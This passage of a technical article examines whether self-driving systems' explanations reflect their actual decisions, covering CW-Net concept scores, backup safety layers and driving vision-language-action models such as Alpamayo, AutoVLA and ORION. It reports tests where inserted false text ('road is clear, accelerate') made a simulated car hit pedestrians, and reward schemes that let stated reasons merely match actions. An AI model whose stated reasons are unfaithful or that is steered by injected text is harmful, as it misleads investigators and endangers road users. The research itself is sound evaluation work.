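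The Rundown also quotes limitations from the researchers' project page, which calls CW-Net a proof of concept and says it was tested with one type of planner in a limited range of scenes. A product would have to avoid distracting drivers. Drivers also needed time to interpret the percentages, though crash investigators would have that time.

### Does the concept cause the choice?

The researchers call their explanations causally faithful, a strong claim that is largely correct for the step they rebuilt. The reward layer receives only the concept values, so if two paths get different rewards, the concepts caused the difference, whereas a rationalisation has no such connection to the decision.

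Anyone with the recorded values could also test the claim easily, without a simulator, because the test only checks which path the planner chooses. For the stop beside the cone, an investigator could set "Approaching stopped vehicle" to its minimum for every candidate path and recalculate the rewards. If the planner then chose to drive on, the concept would have caused the choice to stop. Removing the cone was a weaker test because it showed that the cone was not to blame, but not whether the stop came from the concept or from another part of the car.

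However, the screen shows concept values only for the winning path, and the planner chooses by comparing paths. Suppose the car brakes, and the alternative was driving on. If "Approaching stopped vehicle" is at 80 per cent for braking and 30 per cent for driving on, the concept may well have decided the choice. If it is at 80 per cent for both, a reward layer that adds up weighted concepts gives both paths the same credit for it, so something else decided. The screen shows 80 per cent in both cases, so an explanation also needs the values for the rejected path, which is the foil here, and the car would have to store them.

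A concept's name may not fully describe what the planner uses to choose a path. The labels used in training describe types of scene, and the scene is the same for every candidate path. If the classifier gave each path exactly the label of its scene, all the paths would get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. It must therefore be using finer differences in the numbers, which the labels do not define. These may be harmless. For example, "close to cyclist" could come out higher for a path that passes nearer to the cyclist, as anyone reading the screen would assume. But the numbers could also carry information that has little to do with the name. A planner with 23 per cent precision on its concepts drove almost exactly like the original, which is suspicious, though the reason may be that most driving is routine and rarely depends on getting the concept right.

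An investigator could test each concept separately. For "Close to cyclist", they could add a cyclist to recorded scenes and check whether the value rises most for the paths that pass closest. Until someone does, the evidence better supports saying that the planner chose a path because of the number labelled "Close to cyclist" than saying it chose the path because of a cyclist.

The claim also doesn't cover what happens before the paths are scored. If every path the generator proposes involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concepts are, which may be what happened in the event the researchers dropped. In the design by Phan-Minh and colleagues, a safety filter also removes some paths before scoring. The CW-Net preprint doesn't mention such a filter, but in a planner that had one, the concepts could not explain why a path was missing.

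The claim also doesn't apply to the test with the parked cars, which used a variant of the design in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and had no effect on its choice. The explanation on the screen was probably right, because the car moved off once it was away from the parked cars. But the evidence for this comes only from the experiment, not from the network's design.

### Why the concept fired

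CW-Net can show that the planner treated a scene as an approach to a stopped vehicle, but not why, as the researchers acknowledge. Their earlier prototype-wrapper network compared the current situation with particular stored examples. An engineer investigating the phantom vehicle might have been able to use it to find the recorded scene that the planner was matching and look for what the two scenes had in common. CW-Net doesn't allow this because it uses whole categories of scene instead, an approach the researchers consider more robust.

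The cyclist example shows why this is a problem. In its account of the road test, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* attributes the low reading to missing inputs. Its conclusion suggests that the training data may have included too few cyclists, or that a training technique meant to help with rare cases had not worked. These causes need different fixes. An engineer with only the low reading could have spent months collecting more recordings of cyclists, which would do little for a planner that receives no usable information about them.

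### The planner and the rest of the car

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. Later in the same article, he says the car braked for the cyclist because of a safety backup system. Only the second statement fits the test. The sentence "the planner did not take the cyclist into account" was true, but it does not explain why the car stopped.

This can easily happen because a planner's choice does not fully determine where a car goes. The researchers installed CW-Net using Lab2Car (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), a program for trying out experimental planners on real cars. Lab2Car uses the road edges and the predicted movements of other road users to set limits on where the car may be at each moment. It then calculates a new path that stays as close to the planner's path as those limits allow.

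Lab2Car's corrected path can be very different from the planner's. Heim and colleagues tested Lab2Car with another trained planner in 1,602 simulated scenes of 30 seconds each. When the car simply tracked the planner's path, it had about 57 front collisions per 1,000 scenes and covered an average of 215 metres per scene. With the limits for obstacles and other traffic switched on, it had 8 collisions per 1,000 scenes and covered 136 metres. On a private track, the safety driver had to take over twice when Lab2Car was ignoring moving obstacles, because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. With those limits on, nobody had to take over to prevent a collision. A concept display attached to that planner would have explained the path it proposed, not the corrected path the car followed.

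The CW-Net preprint doesn't identify which of the car's rule-based systems stopped it for the cyclist. Whichever it was, a full explanation would need two parts: "The planner chose a path that would have hit the cyclist, because it had no usable input for cyclists. A backup system stopped the car, because that path broke one of its rules." The second part is easier to get because engineers wrote the backup rules, so the car only has to record which rule applied and when. Uber's records similarly let investigators find the one-second delay in the Tempe crash.

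An account of only one part of the system can make the car seem more dangerous or safer than it is. After the cyclist test, someone who looked only at the planner could conclude that the car was about to hit cyclists all over Las Vegas, while someone who looked only at the car's movements would conclude, as the safety driver did at first, that it handled cyclists well. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to prefer the second account, and it is the only one available if nobody records what the planner chose before the backup stepped in.

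### At the wall

The preprint's concept lists don't include walls or barriers. If the car in the wall crash had been running CW-Net, its record from when it took the fork, 50 metres from the wall, would probably have shown no sign of danger, because the perception system had passed none to the planner.

At 12 metres, perception reported a solid obstacle. The reward layer could take account of it only through its concepts, and the closest was perhaps "Approaching stopped vehicle". An investigator reading the record might waste time looking for a vehicle. Alternatively, all the concepts might have stayed low while a backup system applied the brakes, as with the cyclist.

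The record would be more useful next to the perception output for the same moments, because a disagreement between the two helps locate the fault. The table applies only if the planner has a concept for the object in question.

| Object really there? | In the perception output? | Concept value | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Low | Perception, which missed it |
| Yes | Yes | Low | The planner's inputs or its training |
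| Yes | Yes | High, but the car hits it | The candidate paths, the reward layer, or whatever came after the planner |
| No | No | High | The planner, which matched the scene to the wrong category |

The cyclist belongs in the second row and the wall in the first. So even with a wall concept, CW-Net would not have explained why the crash happened. It would have helped investigators rule out the planner, but they could have done that nearly as well from the perception output alone, which had no wall in it. They would still have needed replays to learn why perception missed the wall.

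CW-Net would do better at exposing an invented story. Suppose the manufacturer claims that the car steered right to avoid a pedestrian, and the planner has a concept for pedestrians. If that concept's value was near zero for every candidate path, the planner did not choose the fork because of a pedestrian. The cyclist test shows that a low value doesn't prove that nobody was there, but it is good evidence about the planner's reason. The manufacturer's claim could then be true only if another system had turned the wheel, which could be checked by comparing the steering log with the planner's chosen path. A high value would be much weaker evidence for the manufacturer's claim, given how often the classifier reported things that were not there.

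All of this depends on the car storing the values for every candidate path, along with the perception output and any backup rule that applied. A live display would be useless in an empty car unless it was saved. Storing this record would take very little space compared with camera footage, because there are few concepts.

MIT News says the researchers could extend CW-Net to more concepts. Someone would have to think of each concept in advance and find enough labelled scenes to train the network on it, but unusual crashes tend to involve things that nobody thought of. A planner that writes its reasons in free text isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, so it could in principle mention a pale wall that no engineer had planned for.

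## Driving models that write down their reasons

A driving vision-language-action model (driving VLA) is a single neural network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a trajectory. Near a crossing it might output "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", along with a trajectory that slows the car. The network builds the sentence one word or part of a word at a time, picking a likely continuation given the images and the words so far. No programmer wrote the sentence or a rule for choosing it. The network learned what is likely from example sentences, so how good its reasons are depends a good deal on who wrote the examples and what they knew.

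### Frogger players and driving instructors

An early version of the idea used Frogger, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog across a busy road. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded people thinking out loud as they played, then adapted language-translation software to turn a program's moves into sentences. MIT Technology Review gives the example "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck".

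Ehsan and colleagues wanted explanations that read as if a human had made the move. They called the method rationalisation and did not present its output as the program's actual reason. According to a follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the network that produced the sentences received the state of the game, the frog's position, the lives left and the move just made, but not the calculation that had selected the move. At best, its sentences could give a reason a person might have had for moving that way. People still found them more satisfying than the alternatives.

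In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues at Berkeley tried to make a car's written explanations reflect the network that drives it. They distinguished rationalisations from "introspective" explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. For training they built BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 videos with more than 77 hours of people driving. Paid annotators who knew US traffic rules imagined they were driving instructors and recorded separately what the driver did and why. For instance, a driver might move into the left lane because a school bus ahead was stopping.

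The driving network in this system gave each region of the image a weight, called attention, and a region with no weight could not affect the steering or speed. In the introspective versions, the network that wrote the explanations either used the same weights or was penalised in training for using different ones. In the rationalising version, it chose its own weights. In one clip, the driving network gave weight to the vehicle in front. The introspective versions produced "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the rationalising one produced "because it's turning to the right".

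Human judges rated the three kinds of explanation almost equally. They rated 250 clips and accepted 66.0 per cent of the explanations from the version with loosely matched attention, 64.0 per cent of the rationalisations and 62.4 per cent of the explanations from the version with identical attention. The gap between the first two is five clips. The judges were rating whether a sentence was correct for the video, and a good rationalisation meets that test. Kim and colleagues also acknowledged that their training sentences were rationalisations, because observers had written them rather than the drivers.

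### How Alpamayo gets from images to a path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a recent and much larger attempt to join words to driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the original design, which works in four steps:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the small units that the network processes.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in these tokens, the car's recent movement and any text, such as a route instruction.
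3. Cosmos-Reason generates the reason, one token at a time.
4. A second, smaller network called the action expert generates the trajectory, using the results that Cosmos-Reason has stored for the images, the movement and the reason.

The action expert starts with random numbers and improves them in a few steps:

new values = old values + δ × v(old values, scene, reason)

Here v is the network's output, the direction in which to adjust the values, and δ is the step size. The researchers trained the network on human drivers' real controls mixed with random noise, and it learned which direction led back to the real controls. It normally takes ten steps of 0.1, or five steps of 0.2 when speed matters.

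The finished values are 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. Simple equations of motion convert the pairs into positions. For a gentle stop from 50 km/h in a straight line, the acceleration would be −2.4 m/s² in about the first 58 pairs and zero in the rest, and the curvature would be zero throughout.

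One decision takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 to generate the reason, which is about 40 tokens long. A version without reasons takes 29 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March 2026. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that it has the same architecture as R1. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion weights for the vision-language model and 2.3 billion for the action expert. By default, the model uses 0.4 seconds of images from four cameras.

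### Who wrote the reasons

NVIDIA's researchers objected that many sentences in earlier collections of driving explanations advised caution without naming a manoeuvre, or gave causes like "sunny weather" and "wide roads". Some cited events that happened after the manoeuvre, because the labellers had watched the whole clip.

Their replacement is the "chain of causation", usually a sentence or two that links a driving decision to its causes. The labeller can choose one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lane. The list of causes is open, so a labeller could include a pale wall. The labelled moment is usually half a second before the driver's behaviour changed. A human labeller notes anything that might matter in the two seconds before that moment, then watches the next six seconds, picks the decision and writes a sentence using only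 the causes already noted.

Labelling this way is slow, so the researchers planned for people to label or check about a tenth of the data. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest from the video, the car's path and a list of its movements. The R1 paper used 700,000 labelled clips, and NVIDIA puts the number of reasons for Alpamayo 1.5 at 3 million.

GPT-5 also judged the quality of a sample of 2,000, and scored the structured reasons 132.8 per cent higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. Using it as both labeller and judge is not ideal, but its verdicts agreed with those of human judges 92 per cent of the time.

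The labelling rules exclude causes that the driver could not yet have known about, but they can't ensure that the stated cause is the one the driver acted on. If someone slowed down to look for a house number and there was a parked van ahead, the label would probably give the van as the cause. Like the BDD-X labels, these are rationalisations, though more disciplined ones. The two-second limit also excludes some real causes, such as a warning sign that the driver passed ten seconds earlier.

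### What the rewards teach

Alpamayo-R1 first learned to drive from recordings, then learned to imitate the labelled reasons together with the paths. The researchers found that imitation still left contradictions between the reasons and the paths. At one stop sign, the written reason said the car would stop and then accelerate, but in the generated path the car stopped halfway and never moved off.

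They tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. For each scene the model generates several attempts, each made up of a reason and a path, and training favours those that beat the group:

advantage = the attempt's score − the group's average score

The score has separate parts for the reason, its agreement with the path, and the path itself. Another AI model gives the reason 0 to 5 points for how well it matches the labelled one. To score agreement, a program reduces the path to simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", then uses fixed rules to check whether the reason describes the same behaviour. It gives 1 point if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if it can't interpret the reason. The path loses points for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

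The researchers tested these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion weights. Displacement error here is the average distance in metres between matching points on the model's most likely path and the human driver's path.

| Training | Displacement error | Reason score (0 to 5) | Agreement (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
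| Plus reward for the reason | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reason and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reason, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, the researchers rewarded only the reasons. The reasons improved a lot but matched the driving less often than before, so judging a car by its explanations can be misleading.

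Adding the agreement reward raised the match to 0.85, a real gain, but the reward only checks the manoeuvre. If the model outputs "slow down because of the pedestrian" and the path slows down, it gets the full point for agreement even if a shadow caused the slowing. The model can also get the point by becoming better at predicting its own path and choosing words to match it, without the words influencing the path. The reward for the reason measures how closely the reason matches a labeller's account of a human driver, so it can't reveal what influenced the model.

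The version of R1 that NVIDIA released did not have this stage. It learned by imitation only, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

### Does the model drive better with reasons?

To find out, the researchers trained three versions of the same model. One outputs only a path, one outputs short manoeuvre labels and a path, and one outputs a reason and a path. Each version proposed six paths per scene and was scored on the displacement error of its best path over about six seconds.

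| Test | Path only | Manoeuvre labels | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, small model, given the route | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Ordinary scenes, 3-billion-weight model, no route | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Difficult scenes, small model, given the route | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

NVIDIA's headline claim of a 12 per cent improvement comes from the last row. The gain is real, but about half of it came from naming the manoeuvre without giving a reason. For the larger model, the share was more than two-thirds. Scoring the best of six paths is also generous, since a moving car has to choose one without knowing which is best.

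In simulated driving on 75 difficult scenes, the model that wrote down its reasons left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for the model that did not. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which NVIDIA describes as a 25 per cent reduction, but the difference is less than one scene in 75 and well within the margin of error. The average distance between departures from the road or close encounters that were the car's fault hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 km).

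NVIDIA's page for Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the 12 per cent figure, although it came from the small version, and still includes the note "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." The page gives new scores for the large model, but none for the same model without reasons.

Better driving doesn't prove that the car follows its written reasons. Learning to produce them may have taught the network to pick out pedestrians and road works, which could help the action expert whatever the reasons say. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 130 methods by NVIDIA researchers, suggests that written reasoning may be most useful as a scaffold during training.

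### On the road

NVIDIA drove a test vehicle through city streets with Alpamayo-R1 and reported that nobody had to intervene. In one example, the car stopped at a red light and turned when the light went green, giving reasons as it drove. The company presents the larger Alpamayo 1.5 mainly as a tool for developers. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) lists its popular uses as labelling data, evaluating other models, answering questions about scenes, customisation, and serving as an "offline teacher" for models small enough to run in a car.

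A small model can learn to copy its teacher model's driving paths without learning to produce reasons, so investigators can't assume that a car logs its reasons just because its maker used Alpamayo.

Researchers often compare it with two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, whose papers report tests on recorded drives and in the CARLA simulator. AutoVLA is too slow for a car. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, measured an average of 10.5 seconds per decision when it generated reasons, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 146 metres in that time.

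### How text can reach the trajectory

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, built AutoVLA, which generates text and a driving path as one sequence. After the text, the model outputs ten action tokens, each chosen from a set of 2,048 and representing half a second of movement. It bases each token on everything before it, including the text as well as the camera images, the navigation instruction and the car's speed and acceleration.

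A larger model wrote most of AutoVLA's training reasons, after the researchers had given it the driver's actual manoeuvre as a hint. The hint reduced nonsense, and human checkers accepted 88.8 per cent of a sample of 3,000. It also meant that the larger model was composing reasons for an action it already knew. In the reinforcement learning stage, the score was

reward = driving quality − λ × penalty for long reasoning

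where λ sets the size of the penalty. Nothing in it rewards a reason for being true. The aim was to skip reasoning in simple scenes, and training may have overdone it. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that the released AutoVLA produced no reasoning in about 60,000 calls. Each time, it output a stock statement that the scene was straightforward. In the wall crash, investigators would have found the same statement right up to the impact.

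In Alpamayo, too, the text comes before the path, and the action expert can use it. But *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that every layer of the action expert also draws on the stored results for the images, the car's past movement and the prompt. If a pedestrian steps out, the action expert can detect this from the images and brake, whatever the text contains. During training the text and the path nearly always fit the same scene, so the network had little reason to learn whether to follow the text or the images when they conflict.

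This differs from CW-Net, the planner whose final layer has to choose a path using only named concepts. Designers of driving VLAs have a good reason not to copy that restriction. A car that steered only by the sentence "Slow down for the pedestrian" would drive badly, because the sentence doesn't specify where the pedestrian is or how quickly to slow down.

ORION, built by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, has a narrower connection between its written answers and its driving. Its language model answers a series of questions about the scene and the right action, then produces a planning token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Another network turns this token into a trajectory without receiving the text. Because the token comes after the answers, it can carry information from them. It can also carry information straight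 from the cameras, and the numbers have no labels that would let an investigator tell the two apart.

As researchers run it, ORION generates six trajectories, one for each possible navigation command, and the command then selects one. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) notes that the language model doesn't receive this command. If ORION turns left because the route goes left, the language model generates the written reason without the command that determined the turn.

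Other designs generate the text and the trajectory side by side. In *AutoMoT* (2026), the parts that handle reasoning and action share information at each layer but can run at different rates. If the text updates less often than the trajectory, the latest reason may describe a scene the car has already left. Even when they update together, they can agree because both respond to the same pedestrian, without either influencing the other. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) argues that in current driving VLAs generally, the text and the trajectory respond to the same input without one influencing the other, even in models designed to generate the text first.

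In all these designs, one would expect the reason to match the path whether or not the reason affected the path. When Manalu and colleagues changed the reasons, the paths moved only slightly.

### The case for written reasons

The developers' argument is partly about readability. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) argues that reasons such as "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" improve safety auditing and build trust. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud*, about the successor to Alpamayo 1.5, makes the commercial argument that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend. But a car that is easier to defend is not necessarily safer, and a court should be wary of a justification that was trained only to match the manoeuvre.

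A better argument, which *Alpamayo-R1* mentions briefly, is that other software can check the text while the car is driving. If the model outputs "keep lane, the road is clear" while the lidar registers a flat surface 40 metres ahead, a monitor could slow the car without knowing which is wrong. The text doesn't need to be faithful for this to work. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* also lists boxes around objects in the image among Alpamayo's outputs, which could help a monitor check that a pedestrian mentioned in the text exists.

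A driving VLA generates its reason before anyone knows how the drive will end, whereas a manufacturer can make up an account after a crash to fit the wreckage. Ten 40-token reasons a second would take up only about 6 megabytes an hour, so developers could save them and search for every time the model mistook a construction barrier for open road.

Although they work for NVIDIA, Tang and colleagues warn that a text can look like reasoning when a separate planner or action network produced the action. Alpamayo's action expert is a separate network, though it has access to the text. A saved "road ahead is clear" from 40 metres out would still help investigators of the wall crash. An end-to-end car may have no list of objects to inspect, in which case the text would be the only readable sign that the software had missed the wall. Investigators would then have to find out whether the same mistake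 caused the car's path.

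## Whether the written reasons steer the car

Even if a driving VLA's log from the wall crash contained the text "road ahead is clear", the model might have produced the same path with any other text. Investigators can test whether the text mattered by changing it and running the model again on the same scene.

### Changing the words and keeping the scene

Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean research university KAIST, published a thorough version of this test in October 2026. They let a model generate its reason and its path for a scene, replaced the reason with an edited one, and had the model generate the path again from the same images, motion history and instructions. For each edit they measured

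response = distance between the path after the edit and the path after the model's own reason

The displacement error is the distance between the two paths. Both paths come from the same model, so a large value means that the path moved, not that it got worse.

Any change of wording alters the numbers that the network calculates from the text, so the path may shift even if the new sentence means the same as the old one. The researchers therefore had a language model paraphrase each reason, and they subtracted the shift that the paraphrase caused in the same scene:

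effect of the edit = response to the edit − response to the paraphrase

Suppose changing the written reason from "stop for the pedestrian" to "carry on at the same speed" moves the car's path by 0.9 metres. If rewording the original as "halt for the person on foot" moves the path by 0.3 metres, the change of meaning accounts for the other 0.6 metres.

Chance can move the path too, because Alpamayo's action expert starts from random numbers. The researchers compared only runs with the same random starting point, and they repeated the experiment with three different ones. They used five edits:

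| Edit | What replaces the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | An empty space |
| Filler | Meaningless characters of the same length | Rows of full stops |
| Swap | A reason from another scene, with a different decision | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to keep up with the car ahead |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with the wrong decision | Nudging left past a truck on the right becomes nudging right past a truck on the left |
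| Negate | A stock sentence that denies the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear |

Delete and filler test whether the model needs any text, while swap, mistake and negate test whether the meaning of the text matters. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved the path.

### Four models and five edits

The researchers ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public set of annotated drives. They also ran AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's data. The figures are average effects in metres.

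| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

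The paths of AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was any text than on what it meant. Editing a mistake into ORION's text moved its path slightly less than paraphrasing the text did. An empty space or a row of full stops is unfamiliar input, which can disturb a path by itself, so the effect of removing or replacing the text doesn't prove that these models need to reason before they can drive.

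Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason moved the path hardly any further than paraphrasing it did, while the three edits that changed the meaning (mistake, swap and negate) moved it 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. The mistake edit also moved Alpamayo-R1's path, but swap and negate moved it much less, although all three should move a path that follows the meaning of the text.

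Manalu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons are only weakly coupled to its driving, because even the largest edit to them had only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. But nobody should expect one sentence to matter as much as all the cameras together. It would be more telling to compare how far the path moved with how far it would have moved if the car had carried out the edited decision.

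An Alpamayo path covers 6.4 seconds, in which a car doing 50 km/h travels 89 metres. If the car brakes gently, at 2.4 m/s², it stops after 40 metres. The average distance between those two paths is about 16 metres, so if an edit changed "keep going" to "stop", a movement of 0.64 metres would be very little. If an edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", the two paths might differ by only a metre or two, and 0.64 metres would be a lot. The average in the table mixes both kinds of edit. It also ignores direction, so a path that moved the wrong way after an edit counts as much as one that moved the right way.

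### "Left" on a road that bends right

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went the way their unedited reasons indicated. They used only scenes where the reason specified left or right, and compared that with the side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and in 66 of 74 from NVIDIA's data. Alpamayo-R1's did so in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

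If this test is fair, Alpamayo 1.5's reasons are useless as a guide to its steering. But the endpoint of a path can mislead, as *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) illustrates with one scene. Alpamayo 1.5 gave the reason "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line the car had been pointing along. An endpoint test would count this as a contradiction, but the road bent to the right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, so it did nudge left.

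The endpoint of a path shows direction well for a turn at a junction, which carries the car many metres to one side. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7.06 metres apart, so they were probably mostly turns. In Alpamayo's reasons, the same words often describe small movements within a lane, which a gentle bend in the road can hide, so the two scores partly measure different manoeuvres.

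Bends may not explain everything. If roads bend left about as often as right, the bends should roughly cancel out over 155 scenes, and the "left" paths should still end a little further left. But for Alpamayo 1.5, the median gap was 0.01 metres. The nudge may be over before the path ends, because a car that has passed a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds. Measuring the car's position in its lane along the whole path would show whether this happens.

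Yu and colleagues came closer to that. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, which rebuilds real drives as 3D scenes, and collected 150 reasons with their paths. Human annotators set aside 50 reasons that did not fit the scene, called for something unsafe or made no sense. They judged that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of the remaining 100. This rate is much higher than 71 of 155, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new figure includes decisions about speed and excludes the bad reasons.

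### A good match without any steering

AutoVLA's path nearly always went the way its text indicated, but reversing the decision in the text barely changed the path. The text and the path may agree because both follow the navigation instruction that AutoVLA receives.

*VLADriveBench*, which Uber researchers published in June 2026, shows the same thing more clearly in ORION. They built simple scenes in CARLA, each with one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a red light. Then they compared what the model's text called for (speeding up, holding speed or slowing down) with the speed the model planned. ORION's text and plan agreed in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13 per cent when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead. Some of this mismatch arose because Alpamayo slowed down early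 and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down.

Next, the researchers replaced ORION's text on an empty road with a description of a pedestrian, an animal or a red light and an instruction to stop. The new text made the planned path about 0.2 metres longer after three seconds. When they kept such a text in place for a whole simulated drive, the car's average speed rose from 6.45 to more than 8 metres per second.

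One of ORION's own earlier texts did slow the car, shortening the path by 0.43 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path by 0.42 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" to the same length shortened it by 0.82 metres, and repeating it 150 times shortened it by 3.7 metres. ORION's text can therefore affect its driving, but through some accident of training rather than through its meaning. Anyone who tested only whether the path moves when the text changes would have called these reasons faithful, which is why controls such as the paraphrase matter.

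Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, drove differently when its written reasons were changed. When the researchers inserted a sentence about stopping for a stationary car, the planned path on the same road was 0.39 metres shorter after two seconds. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. On a second road, the model got stuck in all four attempts while generating text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced that text with a sentence about accelerating on a clear road, the model finished the route in all four attempts.

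The most worrying test placed obstacles in a simulated scene. Without interference, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for them every time. The researchers then kept inserting text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the text had no effect. The researchers infer that the text can override the images when the obstacle does not stand out, but not when it dominates the view. A pale wall in low sun might be more like the pedestrian near the kerb, in which case a false "road ahead is clear" could help cause the crash.

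### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

Three studies tested whether Alpamayo 1.5's written reasons affect its driving, using very different methods. Uber's researchers call the effect strongly causal, the KAIST team calls the coupling weak, and *CausalDriveBench*, from September 2026, found no influence.

| | Manalu and colleagues | *VLADriveBench* | *CausalDriveBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
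| Scenes | 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's data | Two empty roads in CARLA, and some with one obstacle | One real scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light |
| Inserted text | The model's own reason with its decision changed | Fixed sentences about stopping or accelerating | Reasons for caution, emergency braking, accelerating, turning left and turning right |
| Measure | Average movement in any direction, minus that of a paraphrase | Change in forward distance after two seconds, and distance driven in 5.9 seconds | Whether the plotted paths spread out |
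| Result | Up to 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras | 0.39 metres shorter in one plan, 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds | No visible effect |

Much of the conflict between "strong" and "weak" arises because the words refer to different things. *VLADriveBench* bases "strong" on the average change divided by how much the change varies. The result was about 1, which means the effect was dependable but not necessarily big. Gentle braking at 2.4 m/s² would shorten a path by 4.8 metres in two seconds, and a sentence calling for a stop shortened it by less than a tenth of that. The KAIST researchers would presumably have called that weak as well.

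The KAIST test covers one decision at a time, but a car makes many. In Uber's simulated drives, the same sentence affected every new plan, so the small reductions added up, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind where it would have been. For a crash inquiry, a wrong reason that lasts a moment might therefore not matter, but one repeated for several seconds could.

The data may also help explain why the text had more influence in CARLA than on the KAIST data. Alpamayo learned to drive from real camera images, and CARLA's graphics are unfamiliar to it, which probably weakens the images' influence on the path and leaves more room for the text. *VLADriveBench* says its figures for Alpamayo are probably upper bounds for this reason. The KAIST data are in the format the model was built for.

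Although their summaries suggest less agreement, both studies found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5's path, affects Alpamayo-R1's less, and does not affect ORION's in any sensible way. In Uber's test, the sentences about stopping shortened R1's path by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two Alpamayo models is that 1.5 had an extra stage of training that rewards agreement between the reason and the manoeuvre. But *VLADriveBench* notes that 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

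*CausalDriveBench* is harder to reconcile with the other findings. When the model could see the images, a clear view may again have overridden the text, since the green light and open junction left little doubt about what to do. But the five contradictory reasons still produced similar paths when the researchers hid the images and the car's motion history, which left the model with little besides the text. One possible explanation is that the edited text never reached the action expert. A second scene in which some text did change the path would help rule this out. Until then, one scene is weak evidence against two studies with hundreds of runs.

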